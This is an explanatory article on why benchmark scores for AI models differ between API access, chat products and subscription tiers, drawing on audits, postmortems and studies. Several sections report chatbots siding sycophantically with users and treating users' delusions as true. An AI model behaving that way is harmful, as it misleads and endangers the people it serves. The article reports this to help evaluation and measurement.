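# Do tests of consumer AI agent products show what enterprises and developers get?

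## What lies between a model and the person who uses it

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as comparing suppliers, filling in a spreadsheet or repairing a program. Vendors, universities and journalists test agents by giving them a set of tasks and counting how many they complete correctly. Testers can subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, paste each task into the text box and save the response, as any customer would. They can instead write a program that sends the tasks directly to the same company's models and records the replies.

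Testing a model through an API is not quite interchangeable with testing it through a chatbot interface, even though the model often has the same name in both. A good deal of software sits between a model and a person, and the two methods pass through different parts of it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to seven systems by both methods, and the API replies scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average.

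### The parts and their names

The *model* is the trained network itself, apart from any product. Text goes in and text comes out; on its own it cannot open a web page or save a file. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its steps and manages what it remembers during a task. The model writes out a request to open a certain address, the harness opens the page and feeds the contents back, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Add instructions and an interface, and the result is an *agent product*. (Usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is an attempt to sort out the vocabulary, and many people say "scaffold" where this text says "harness".)

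Every test of an agent tests the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to driving the whole car under various conditions. *How good is your harness?* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical computing tasks, picking the best harness gained about as much as picking the best model.

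The *API*, or application programming interface, lets developers send requests to a model and set its options. The *chat interface* is the website or app where a person types tasks and reads answers. Both are *access routes*. On the chat route, the models, settings and usage limits a customer gets depend on the *subscription tier*, the plan their account is on. *Reasoning effort* is the setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. More effort generally improves answers, but it takes more time and costs more.

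The route to a model, such as a subscription or the API, is separate from the harness. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accepts either a ChatGPT login, which draws on the subscription, or a developer's own API key, which is billed at API prices, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. So readers cannot tell from "we used the API" which harness ran the tasks.

### One task, from the text box to the file

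Suppose a customer gives ChatGPT a list of 20 suppliers and asks it to find their email addresses and put them in a spreadsheet. The customer has already chosen between two modes, Chat, which is for conversation, and Work, the agent product that OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presents Work as an agent that gathers information across apps and files and produces finished sheets, slides and documents. According to *ChatGPT Work*, Chico State's guide for its staff and students, Work can run code with internet access, operate a browser and keep a set of working files. If a test report names only "ChatGPT", readers can't tell which mode the tester used.

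The models a person can use in ChatGPT depend on their account and plan. In Chat, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users get the small GPT-5.6 Luna, while subscribers to the paid Plus plan can use GPT-6 Sol at medium or high effort. Work has its own list of models, which also varies by plan. Defaults can differ even between people on the same plan. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October, its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) said that Work's default presets might include Terra at medium effort for some Plus and Pro users, where others had GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. A tester who keeps the default settings could be in either group.

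Next the product adds what it has stored about the customer. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, reconstructed this part about three weeks after the launch, mostly by probing the product with Codex's help, so the details may have changed since. Shlok found that, by default, each new task starts with a compressed summary of recent tasks and files, plus a running profile of the user. This is convenient for customers, but unless a tester switches these features off, fifty tasks pasted one after another into one account are not fifty independent trials. All of this added text also takes up room in the *context window*, the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model can take into account at once.

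Chat products also put a block of instructions that the customer never sees, the *system prompt*, in front of the request. A plain API request has no system prompt unless the developer writes one. Anthropic publishes only the core of the system prompt for its Claude apps. The blogger Simon Willison quotes an answer from Claude describing further blocks that the app adds when features such as memory, web search and file creation are on. Willison took this as showing that important parts remain unpublished, though a model's description of its own instructions isn't the firmest evidence. The hidden text also changes between versions. Anthropic removed 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its Fable 5 generation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

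The model a customer selects usually answers, but routing can send a request to a different one. Anthropic explains in the Claude app's published instructions that Claude Opus 5 answers questions to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics, which happens on average in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A batch of cybersecurity questions might trigger this switch, though a request for a list of suppliers is unlikely to. Usage limits can also change the model. On the $200 Pro plan, a customer who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro drops automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. A long test run can trigger such a switch, called a *fallback*, partway through.

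Work and the API also differ in how reasoning effort is set. Customers using Work choose it with a slider, whose highest levels may be hidden until they enable them in the settings. Developers using the API can set it in each request. OpenAI's developer guide lists values from "none" to "max", though a model may not support all of them. If the developer doesn't set a value, the model uses its default.

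The request reaches the model only at this stage. The model runs on the provider's serving computers, which queue requests, group them and reuse stored work. Outsiders can see very little of this process. Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to the closest API model they could find in the documentation. They list as their central limitation that nobody outside the company can confirm that the product and the API use the same saved version of the network. *End-user latency*, the time from submitting a task to receiving the finished result, depends partly on how busy the serving computers are.

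The supplier task depends mostly on the agent's tools. Shlok describes Work as running on the Codex harness in a rented share of a cloud computer, with 20 gigabytes of memory for Pro accounts and 14 for Plus. The browser runs as a separate service in a datacentre, and some websites block such browsers. Amazon's US site rejected it and Google Photos repeatedly timed out, though both jobs worked when the agent ran on Shlok's own machine. If a supplier's site shows a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, the agent may attempt it only with the customer's permission, so the spreadsheet may have to wait until the customer replies.

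The last layer is the display. Work shows the finished sheet in an interactive viewer, while the API returns raw data that someone's code has to turn into a file. A developer who sent only the supplier sentence and the list to a bare API, with no tools, would get whatever addresses the model could produce from training, without a web search or a spreadsheet.

### When the layers change and the model doesn't

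In spring 2026 users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them in the model. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent gradually lost its record of why it had done things, until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a hidden instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April after one evaluation showed that it caused a 3 percent drop.

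The API was unaffected throughout. A tester running Claude Code on 17 April and another calling the API through their own harness could both have published a score for "Opus 4.7", but only the first would have measured the effect of the word limit. Some of the faults also affected developers using the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents from Claude Code's parts.

### Who controls what

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, divide control over such a chain among a model provider, an application developer and a user. They observe that each can typically see and change only its own components. In a consumer chat product, the provider is also the application developer. On the API, the customer takes over that role and controls most of the settings. The table below shows who controls each layer on three routes, using ChatGPT as the example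 for the first two. The layers are those that Wang and colleagues distinguish, except for the handling of the typed text.

| Layer | Consumer chat account | Managed enterprise seat | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and routing | Customer picks the plan and a model from its list; provider sets the list and the fallbacks | Administrators decide which models each role may use; provider sets the rest | Developer names the model in the request |
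| Stored context | Customer and provider | Employee and provider, within limits administrators set | Developer |
| Hidden instructions | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Reasoning effort | Customer, within the plan; provider sets the default | Employee, within the workspace's limits; administrators can set the default | Developer |
| Model | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Tools | Provider supplies them; customer connects apps and approves actions | Administrators allow or block apps, browser and network access | Developer |
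| Serving computers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Display | Provider | Provider | Developer |

### Two kinds of enterprise use

The middle and right-hand columns are both "enterprise", which causes a lot of confusion.

Some enterprises buy managed seats, which are accounts in the chat product for their staff, overseen by an administrator. These employees use much the same product as consumers, but with different settings. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it was off by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces until an owner enabled it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. The $100 Pro plan for individuals included it, so for a while an employee of a large company could have had a weaker model than a freelancer. Smaller firms on the Business plan have two kinds of seat, and their models and features also depend on the workspace's settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business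 models and limits*. The Enterprise terms also forbid automatic extraction of data, which gives anyone testing a managed seat a reason to do it by hand.

Other enterprises build their own software that calls the API, or buy it from a specialist. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, catalogued 30 widely used agents: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise workflow agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A workflow agent and a chat product may therefore use the same model but have very little else in common.

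Whether a test of a consumer product shows what an enterprise gets depends on how the enterprise gets the model. With managed seats, the administrator's settings matter most. A system built on the API may share only the model and its serving computers with the tested product, and even that is hard to verify.

### What a test can aim at

The right test setup also depends on what the tester wants to know. Testing the best a model can do calls for high effort, a good harness and perhaps several attempts. To find what a typical customer gets, the tester should use an ordinary plan, default settings and the first answer. When Claude Code defaulted to medium effort, most users kept that setting, even though Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind them they could change it. A firm about to deploy an agent needs to know what its own system will do with its own data. Mohammadi and colleagues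 point out that an agent acting for an employee has to respect that employee's access rights, so the same request can succeed for one employee and fail for another. No public score measures how a firm's own access rules affect results. Anthropic advises teams building agents to start testing with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures.

The same agent's success rate also depends on what the user is trying to do. Suppose an agent gets the supplier task right in three runs out of four, and the runs are independent. A customer who tries once has a 75 percent chance of a good spreadsheet. A researcher who gives the agent three tries and counts any success, a measure known as pass@3, will report 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. A firm that needs the job done correctly three nights in a row has a chance of 0.75³, or about 42 percent, that all three runs succeed, a measure known as pass^3.

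Wang and colleagues use the term *context validity* for whether a measurement made in one setting holds in another, and the supplier task shows how it can fail. If Work lost marks because four of the 20 suppliers' websites refuse browsers in datacentres, the score would be fair for someone using Work on the web, who would have met the same refusals. It would be too low as a measure of the model, because the same agent running on a desktop computer might have got in. The refusals would not matter to a firm whose own system takes addresses from a purchased database of suppliers.

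## The same model through the API and through the chat interface

Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.4 points between API and chat scores across 63 comparisons, but the gap varied widely. The scores were equal in four comparisons and the chat score was higher in seven. In another, the API score was 28 points higher. To adjust a published score for the access route, a reader would need to know which of these cases it resembles.

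### How the audit worked

Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven systems between 6 March and 24 May 2026. Two were OpenAI's (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three were Anthropic's (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two were Google's (Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking settings). For each, they compared the chat website with the closest API model on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

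Six of the benchmarks test general ability with short questions, most of them multiple choice. Together they contain 28,659 questions, too many to run repeatedly through a chat website, so the group used a published selection of the 858 most informative. The other three benchmarks concern how a chatbot treats its users. BBQ checks for social stereotypes, AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of expert facts, and AITA measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. AITA uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, each paired with a version in which the poster is in the wrong. A system fails a pair if it tells both posters they did nothing wrong.

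A program typed each question into the chat box of a real account while other programs prepared the same question for the API. They waited until all were ready before submitting, so the requests left within seconds of each other and a model update was unlikely to come between them. Every question went into a new conversation, with memory and personalisation switched off. (According to one appendix, however, the BBQ questions followed one another in a single session, and a check on two systems with fresh conversations produced about the same scores.) The group turned off all tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's website has no switch for web search, so every Gemini prompt, on the website and through the API, began with a request not to search. The group ran everything five times and scored both sets of answers with the same software. One author then checked 1,280 scored answers by hand and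 disagreed with the software on 17.

### The gap by benchmark and by system

The 95 percent interval for the average gap runs from 1.2 to 5.6 points. This interval allows for the gap to differ on other benchmarks, so it is the one to use for a benchmark that the audit didn't include. A second calculation treats these nine benchmarks as fixed and resamples only the questions, which gives 3.2 points with an interval of 2.8 to 3.6.

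| Benchmark | What it asks | Questions | API (%) | Chat (%) | Gap (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 145 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 237 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | How a scene continues | 93 | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 96 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 154 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
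| WinoGrande | Which of two words fits | 133 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 200 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert facts | 200 | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 | 0.96 |
| AITA | Siding with the user | 100 pairs | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 | 0.50 |

AITA raises the average because its gap is more than twice the next largest. Without it, the average gap is about 2.3 points. AITA measures whether a system flatters people, which isn't what most readers expect a benchmark score to measure.

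However, most of the ability questions are easy for these models, so a small gap in points can be a large relative change in errors. On GSM8K, the systems got 1.3 percent of the answers wrong through the API and 3.0 percent wrong in chat. That gap is only 1.7 points, but it means a customer would have to correct more than twice as many answers in chat.

All seven systems scored higher through the API.

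| System | API advantage (points) | Agreement between runs, API (%) | Agreement between runs, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1 | 96.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

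Testing seven systems on nine benchmarks gives 63 pairings. The difference between the API and chat was statistically significant in 42 of them, after correcting for multiple tests, and 40 of those favoured the API. The other two favoured chat, and both involved GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored 91.3 percent in chat and 88.3 percent through the API on HellaSwag, and 93.9 and 91.5 percent on BBQ. At the other end, Claude Haiku passed 72.6 percent of the AITA pairs through the API and 44.2 percent in chat. Claude Opus showed no significant gap on five of the six ability benchmarks. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap for a particular system on a particular task.

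The last two columns give *test–retest agreement*, how often two runs of the same question under the same conditions are both right or both wrong. It averaged 96.9 percent through the API and 94.8 percent in chat. Most of the difference comes from ChatGPT, where agreement was 5.6 points lower than through the API for GPT 5.4 Thinking and 3.9 points lower for GPT 5.3 Instant. For the other five systems, it was about one point lower. Running each question once therefore gives a less repeatable result in ChatGPT than through the API, as well as a lower score on average.

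Wang and colleagues also compared how the two routes ranked the seven systems. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order on both routes, and 0 means no relation between the orders. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, but it depended heavily on how close the systems' scores were. On GSM8K, where the correlation was 0.07, the seven API scores lie between 97.9 and 99.1 percent, a difference of about three questions out of 237, so the API order was mostly luck. On AA-Omniscience, the API scores range from 14 to 63 percent, and the two routes gave nearly the same order. An API ranking therefore carries over to chat quite well where systems differ a lot.

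Some reversals involved larger margins. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet scored 92.4 percent through the API and Claude Haiku scored 87.3, but in chat Haiku was slightly ahead, 89.0 to 88.3. A chat customer who paid for the bigger model because of the API scores would have gained nothing on this kind of question.

### Nineteen points on WinoGrande

The largest gap on any ability benchmark was on WinoGrande, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0 percent through the API and 75.0 percent in chat, or about 125 and 100 right answers out of 133. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it, like "Nadia lent Carol a coat because ___ was cold". These questions are not hard for a model of this kind, so the low chat score needs an explanation.

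In chat, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 75.0 percent with an agreement of 77.5 percent, down from 95.9 percent through the API. The chat result looks a lot like guessing on half the questions. With two options per question, a system that always answered half the questions correctly and guessed on the rest would average 75 percent accuracy and 75 percent agreement between runs.

Guessing can't explain the whole gap, though, because the five runs seem to have differed from one another by more than guessing allows. Wang and colleagues report a standard error of 4.9 points for the gap, which over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. Guessing on half the questions would give a standard deviation of three or four points. So some runs probably went much worse than others, which would fit a particular account or session getting a different setting. The audit found no statistically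 reliable differences between accounts, but its ChatGPT check used GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ, so it doesn't rule out that explanation here.

Skipping the reasoning step wouldn't explain the chat product's lower score either. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT 5.4 through the API with reasoning disabled, and it scored 85.4 percent on WinoGrande, ten points higher than the "Thinking" version in chat.

This one cell carries a lot of weight. The simple average of GPT 5.4 Thinking's nine gaps is 5.0 points, and without WinoGrande it is 3.3. (The 4.6 in the table comes from a statistical model that gives benchmarks with more questions more weight.)

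### Trying to reproduce the chat scores through the API

If settings that developers can change caused the gap, testers could copy those settings and keep using the API. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of settings.

The chat interface's hidden system prompt was an obvious possible explanation for the difference. For five of the systems, the group added publicly circulating copies of the system prompt to the start of the API requests. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, which was not significantly different from the chat figure of 94.8 percent.

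Adding the leaked system prompt didn't close the accuracy gap between the API and the chat interface. Wang and colleagues report that the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the 45 cells listed in their own appendix gives different figures, 3.8 points before and 4.2 after. The averages also hide large changes for individual models. With the system prompt added, GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3 to 63.0 percent on HellaSwag, though it scored 91.3 in chat. Claude Opus rose from 79.2 to 88.0 percent on AITA, though it scored 68.1 in chat. The prompt did help for Gemini Fast, whose average gap shrank by nearly half. The circulated texts may be incomplete or out of date, so this experiment can't show that the real hidden instructions are harmless. It does show that adding a leaked prompt to the API can't replace testing the product, and can make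 the match worse.

The second kind was sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. The group varied these for four models on two benchmarks, BBQ and HellaSwag. It found no significant effect on accuracy in any of the eight tests, and the largest difference between settings was 1.6 points. Randomness in word choice is therefore an unlikely cause, at least for questions whose answer is a single letter.

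Reasoning effort was the third factor tested, on the same models and benchmarks. One of the eight tests found a significant effect, a range of 2.2 points for GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag. Claude Sonnet had a larger range on HellaSwag, 4.2 points, but with three runs per setting it could have been chance. This is much weaker evidence than the sampling result. GPT 5.4 Thinking had only small gaps between the API and the chat interface on BBQ and HellaSwag, 2.0 and 0.6 points. Nobody ran the effort test on WinoGrande, where the gap was 19 points.

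It is also unclear how much reasoning effort the API model used in the main comparison, because Wang and colleagues list a thinking level for each of the two Gemini API models but no effort level for GPT 5.4 Thinking. In the effort test on HellaSwag, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 81.7 percent with reasoning disabled, 92.1 at low effort, 92.9 at medium and 94.4 at high. Its API score in the main comparison was 94.6, so it probably ran at or near high effort there. If the chat accounts ran at lower effort, that difference explains part of the ChatGPT gap, and a customer might be able to remove it by changing a menu setting.

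Outsiders can't test the possibilities that remain after these experiments. The chat product may use a different saved version of the model, a different group of servers, or unpublished instructions and filters. Time of day seems not to matter, since the hour at which the group collected an answer accounted for about 0.1% or less of the variation in correctness for every system.

### Is the gap as large as a model version?

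Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that switching from the API to chat can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. People are likely to repeat that claim, but the numbers don't really support it.

The comparison sets GPT 5.4 Thinking's average gap of 5.0 points between the API and the chat interface against an average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, both through the API. The 4.5 is an average of absolute differences, so it counts a benchmark the same way whether the newer version did better or worse. The 5.0 is an average of signed differences, but absolute differences would give the same result for this system because the API scored higher on all nine benchmarks. However, GPT 5.4 Thinking has the largest gap of the seven systems, and the average across all seven is 3.4 points.

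The bigger problem is that the comparison used GPT 5.4 with reasoning disabled, to match GPT 5.3 Instant. In that form, the newer model averaged 84.7 percent against 86.0 for the older one and scored higher only on AITA. Going back a version would therefore have raised the average score by 1.3 points. The 4.5 points are a reasonable measure of how much the two models differ, but not of what a customer would lose by using the older one.

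A ChatGPT customer chooses between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking. On a simple average of the nine benchmarks, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 3.7 points higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, but only 0.8 points higher in chat. WinoGrande accounts for much of this discrepancy, but even without it the difference between the models was 4.3 points through the API and 2.4 in chat. API scores would therefore have overstated how much a chat customer gained from the better model, which is probably the practical point intended in the abstract.

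### Which customers the audit describes

All five ChatGPT accounts in the audit were Enterprise accounts, while the Claude accounts were on Pro and the Google accounts on AI Pro, both plans for individuals. The ChatGPT results therefore compare a managed enterprise seat with the API, and the gap doesn't show that consumers get a worse product than companies do. A company that buys chat seats for its staff based on API scores faces the same problem as a private customer. The group tested only one plan per provider, so it is unknown how a free or cheaper ChatGPT account would have scored.

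Matching chat products to API models by name is also imperfect, even where the match looks best. For GPT 5.3 Instant, the group used an API model that OpenAI offers specifically as a copy of the one in ChatGPT, and the results still differed by 2.4 points.

The most important limit for a buyer of agents is that the audit contains no agent tasks. Every question was a single message with a short answer, and the group switched the tools off to keep the comparison fair. On a task like the supplier spreadsheet, the chat product might do better than a bare API request because it comes with a browser and a file system, or it might do worse than a developer's own harness. A gap of two or three points on multiple-choice questions is not enough to predict either result.

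### Manner changes more than knowledge

AITA, where the gap was largest, is about how a system treats its user. Most other comparisons of API and chat have also looked at this, and they often find large differences, but the direction varies from one comparison to another.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in long conversations where another model, Kimi K2, played a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages by hand into ChatGPT on Plus accounts. For the API version, the messages went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. There were 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and route. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour,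 such as suggesting professional help. They gave each instance one to three points, depending on its strength.

| Average points per reply | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Helpful behaviour | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

The API performed far worse than the chat interface for ChatGPT-4o but slightly better for ChatGPT-5, so a safety tester using only the API would have exaggerated the improvement from the older model to the newer one. The ChatGPT-4o difference is well supported, although it shrank as the conversations went on and disappeared after about turn 15. The ChatGPT-5 difference is less certain, because the two harmful scores are well within each other's margin of error and the difference in helpful scores is borderline with 14 conversations per interface. The two graders also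 agreed only moderately.

The evidence that content moderation differs between the API and the chat interface is weaker than the headline of *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) suggests. *Dual Standards* compared the API and chat answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 gave to 100 sensitive statements in October 2025, and asked judges which answer in each pair held back more. GPT-4o, one of the judges, rated the chat answer as more restricted in 18 percent of cases for both systems, and the API answer as more restricted in 9 percent for Gemini and 13 percent for ChatGPT. It rated the rest the same. Claude Haiku, a second judge, found a much larger difference and rated the ChatGPT website as more restricted in 78 percent of cases. Human raters found almost no difference. They chose the chat answer 6 times and the API answer 4 times for Gemini, and 3 times against once for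 ChatGPT. All three judgements point the same way, but the judges disagree widely and the human result rests on a handful of statements, so the evidence supports little more than the claim that chat is somewhat more cautious.

Answer length was easier to measure. Gemini's answers were longer through the API, averaging 2,333 characters against 1,746 in chat, while ChatGPT's were longer in chat, averaging 2,752 characters, nearly double the 1,389 from the API.

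The contrast between manner and content is clearest on health questions. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service and put each one to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. To match the settings for GPT-5.4, they used Extended Thinking in ChatGPT and high reasoning effort in the API, with web search on in both. GPT-5.3's chat answers were longer than its API answers (377 words against 268), and more of them invited the user to continue, for example by asking for more details (98 percent against 71 percent). With GPT-5.4, such invitations were less common in chat answers than in API answers (67 percent against 99 percent).

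The medical content barely depended on the route. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests and referrals that each answer mentioned and calculated how much any two lists overlapped. For GPT-5.3, two answers from the same route overlapped by 65 percent on average, and two from different routes by 62 percent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 62 and 59 percent. Asking the same question twice changed the content far more than switching routes did. Testers can probably use the API without much harm if they are checking whether the medical advice is right, but they can't use it to learn whether patients will understand the advice or whether the chatbot will ask a worried person the right follow-up question.

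Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found the widest gap of all, on a single question. They asked models from four companies to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnic groups and migration. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave it an average of 75.0 through the API and 5.5 on the website. Thirteen of the fifteen website runs returned a bare 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42, which looks more like a malfunction than a real rating. Gemini 3 Pro rated the argument lower through the API (15.0) than on the website (35.7), while GPT-5.2 gave practically the same rating on both (20.0 and 20.6). Every model answered sensibly by either route on two control statements, one plainly true and one plainly false.

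Sometimes a model answered through one interface but refused through the other. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the argument in all 15 runs on the website but gave it a score of 25 every time through the API.

Scarso and colleagues report that they dropped OpenRouter after first using it, because its scores differed from those of the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points. Kirgis and colleagues sent all their API conversations through OpenRouter, so some of the difference they measured between API and chat could be a difference between OpenRouter and OpenAI.

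### When the name stays and the model changes

A comparison of the API and the chat interface should also say when each was tested, because a model's behaviour through the API can change within months. Spiral-Bench, the public benchmark from which Kirgis and colleagues took their prompts, was run on the ChatGPT-5 endpoint in mid-August 2025, just after the model's launch. The endpoint produced roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it in early October, with the same 14 prompts and the same model as grader, that ratio was roughly reversed. The behaviour of ChatGPT-4o's endpoint hardly changed over the same two months.

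At least part of this has a mundane explanation. OpenAI's documentation says that the endpoint, "gpt-5-chat-latest", points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, so the model behind it can change. Developers can often request a dated version instead, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT 5.4, which lets later testers know which version was used. But the chat product may no longer use that version, so a tester has to choose between following the product and being able to repeat the test.

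Kirgis and colleagues point out that most business and coding customers use other endpoints, without "chat" in the name. Even if ChatGPT matched its special endpoint perfectly, that would not show what those customers get.

The chat interface gives testers no version number to track. When Scarso and colleagues first tested Grok 4's website, in late October and early November 2025, its ratings of the pseudo-scientific argument ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later, nearly all were around 71. The API average was 24.8 both times. Between the two tests, on 7 November, Musk reposted a claim that xAI had updated Grok's system prompt, but the company published nothing about it. A tester who used the website across both weeks would have mixed results from two different products under one name, and checking the API wouldn't have revealed the change.

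Anthropic has published more than most companies about such changes, at least the accidental ones. Its two accounts of quality problems, from September 2025 and April 2026, describe faults in different layers, and which customers noticed depended on the layer.

According to InfoQ (2025), the faults of August and September 2025 were three problems in the serving computers. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window, affecting 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a wrong setting on some of the API's servers, corrupted answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for between a few days and just over a week. The third, a compiler bug, affected the choice of the next word in Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page from the time, lists the Claude app, the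 developer console, the API and Claude Code as affected, but doesn't break this down by fault.

Customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud were mostly unaffected by the faults. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that under 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's Vertex AI were misdirected, and that the corrupted answers didn't reach outside platforms. Two enterprises that both used "Claude Sonnet 4 through an API" in the last week of August could therefore have had noticeably different results. The faults affected both the Claude app and Anthropic's own API, so a comparison of the two that week might have found no gap even though both scores were too low.

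In that account Anthropic also denies ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Many users suspect companies of doing this. The Stanford group's data from the following spring are limited but consistent with the denial, since Claude's scores barely varied by hour or day of the week.

The three Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 were in the product layer. They also affected Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, but not the API. Anthropic doesn't list the ordinary Claude chat app among the affected products, so the faults shouldn't have affected the Stanford audit, which was collecting Claude answers at the time. All three changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the last one, the word limit, also affected Opus 4.7.

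Anthropic had trouble detecting these faults in its own tests. The word limit went through several weeks of internal testing without lowering scores on the evaluations the company was running. The 3 percent loss appeared only later, when engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The bug that cleared old reasoning was even harder to find, because it occurred only after a session had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. A benchmark that gives an agent one task after another without a break would never have triggered it, but a customer who took a break in the middle of a task could have. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the version it keeps for testing new features.

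## What the subscription tier changes

Subscription plans create differences on purpose, unlike the faults Anthropic described, which were accidents that the company fixed once it found them. A plan determines which model answers, how much reasoning the model can do, how much text it can take in, which agent features are available, how much the customer can use it, and what happens when the allowance runs out. Any of these can change a test score, and vendors revise them often, so a tester who writes only "we used the paid version" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

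### Which model answers

OpenAI calls the sizes of its recent models Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra, from cheapest to most capable. In ChatGPT's Chat mode, Astra is called GPT-6 Pro. The table shows what each plan offered in early December 2026, according to OpenAI.

| ChatGPT plan | Highest option in Chat | GPT-6 Astra in Work |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Think, using GPT-5.6 Luna | Not listed |
| Plus | High, using GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 | Yes |
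| Pro | GPT-6 Pro | Yes |
| Business | GPT-6 Pro | Yes, but limited on Standard seats |
| Enterprise | GPT-6 Pro, if the workspace allows it | If the workspace allows it |

Plus subscribers have Astra in Work and Codex but not in Chat, a split OpenAI had already described at the end of October. A tester with a Plus account can therefore reach the company's best model by pasting tasks into Work, but not by pasting the same tasks into Chat.

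Google also splits its models by subscription tier. According to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, in early December the $19.99 AI Pro plan included the Gemini 4 Neon model in the Gemini app. The larger Gemini 4 Carbon was for AI Ultra subscribers, but AI Pro subscribers in some countries could use Carbon in AI Mode, the chat feature of Google Search.

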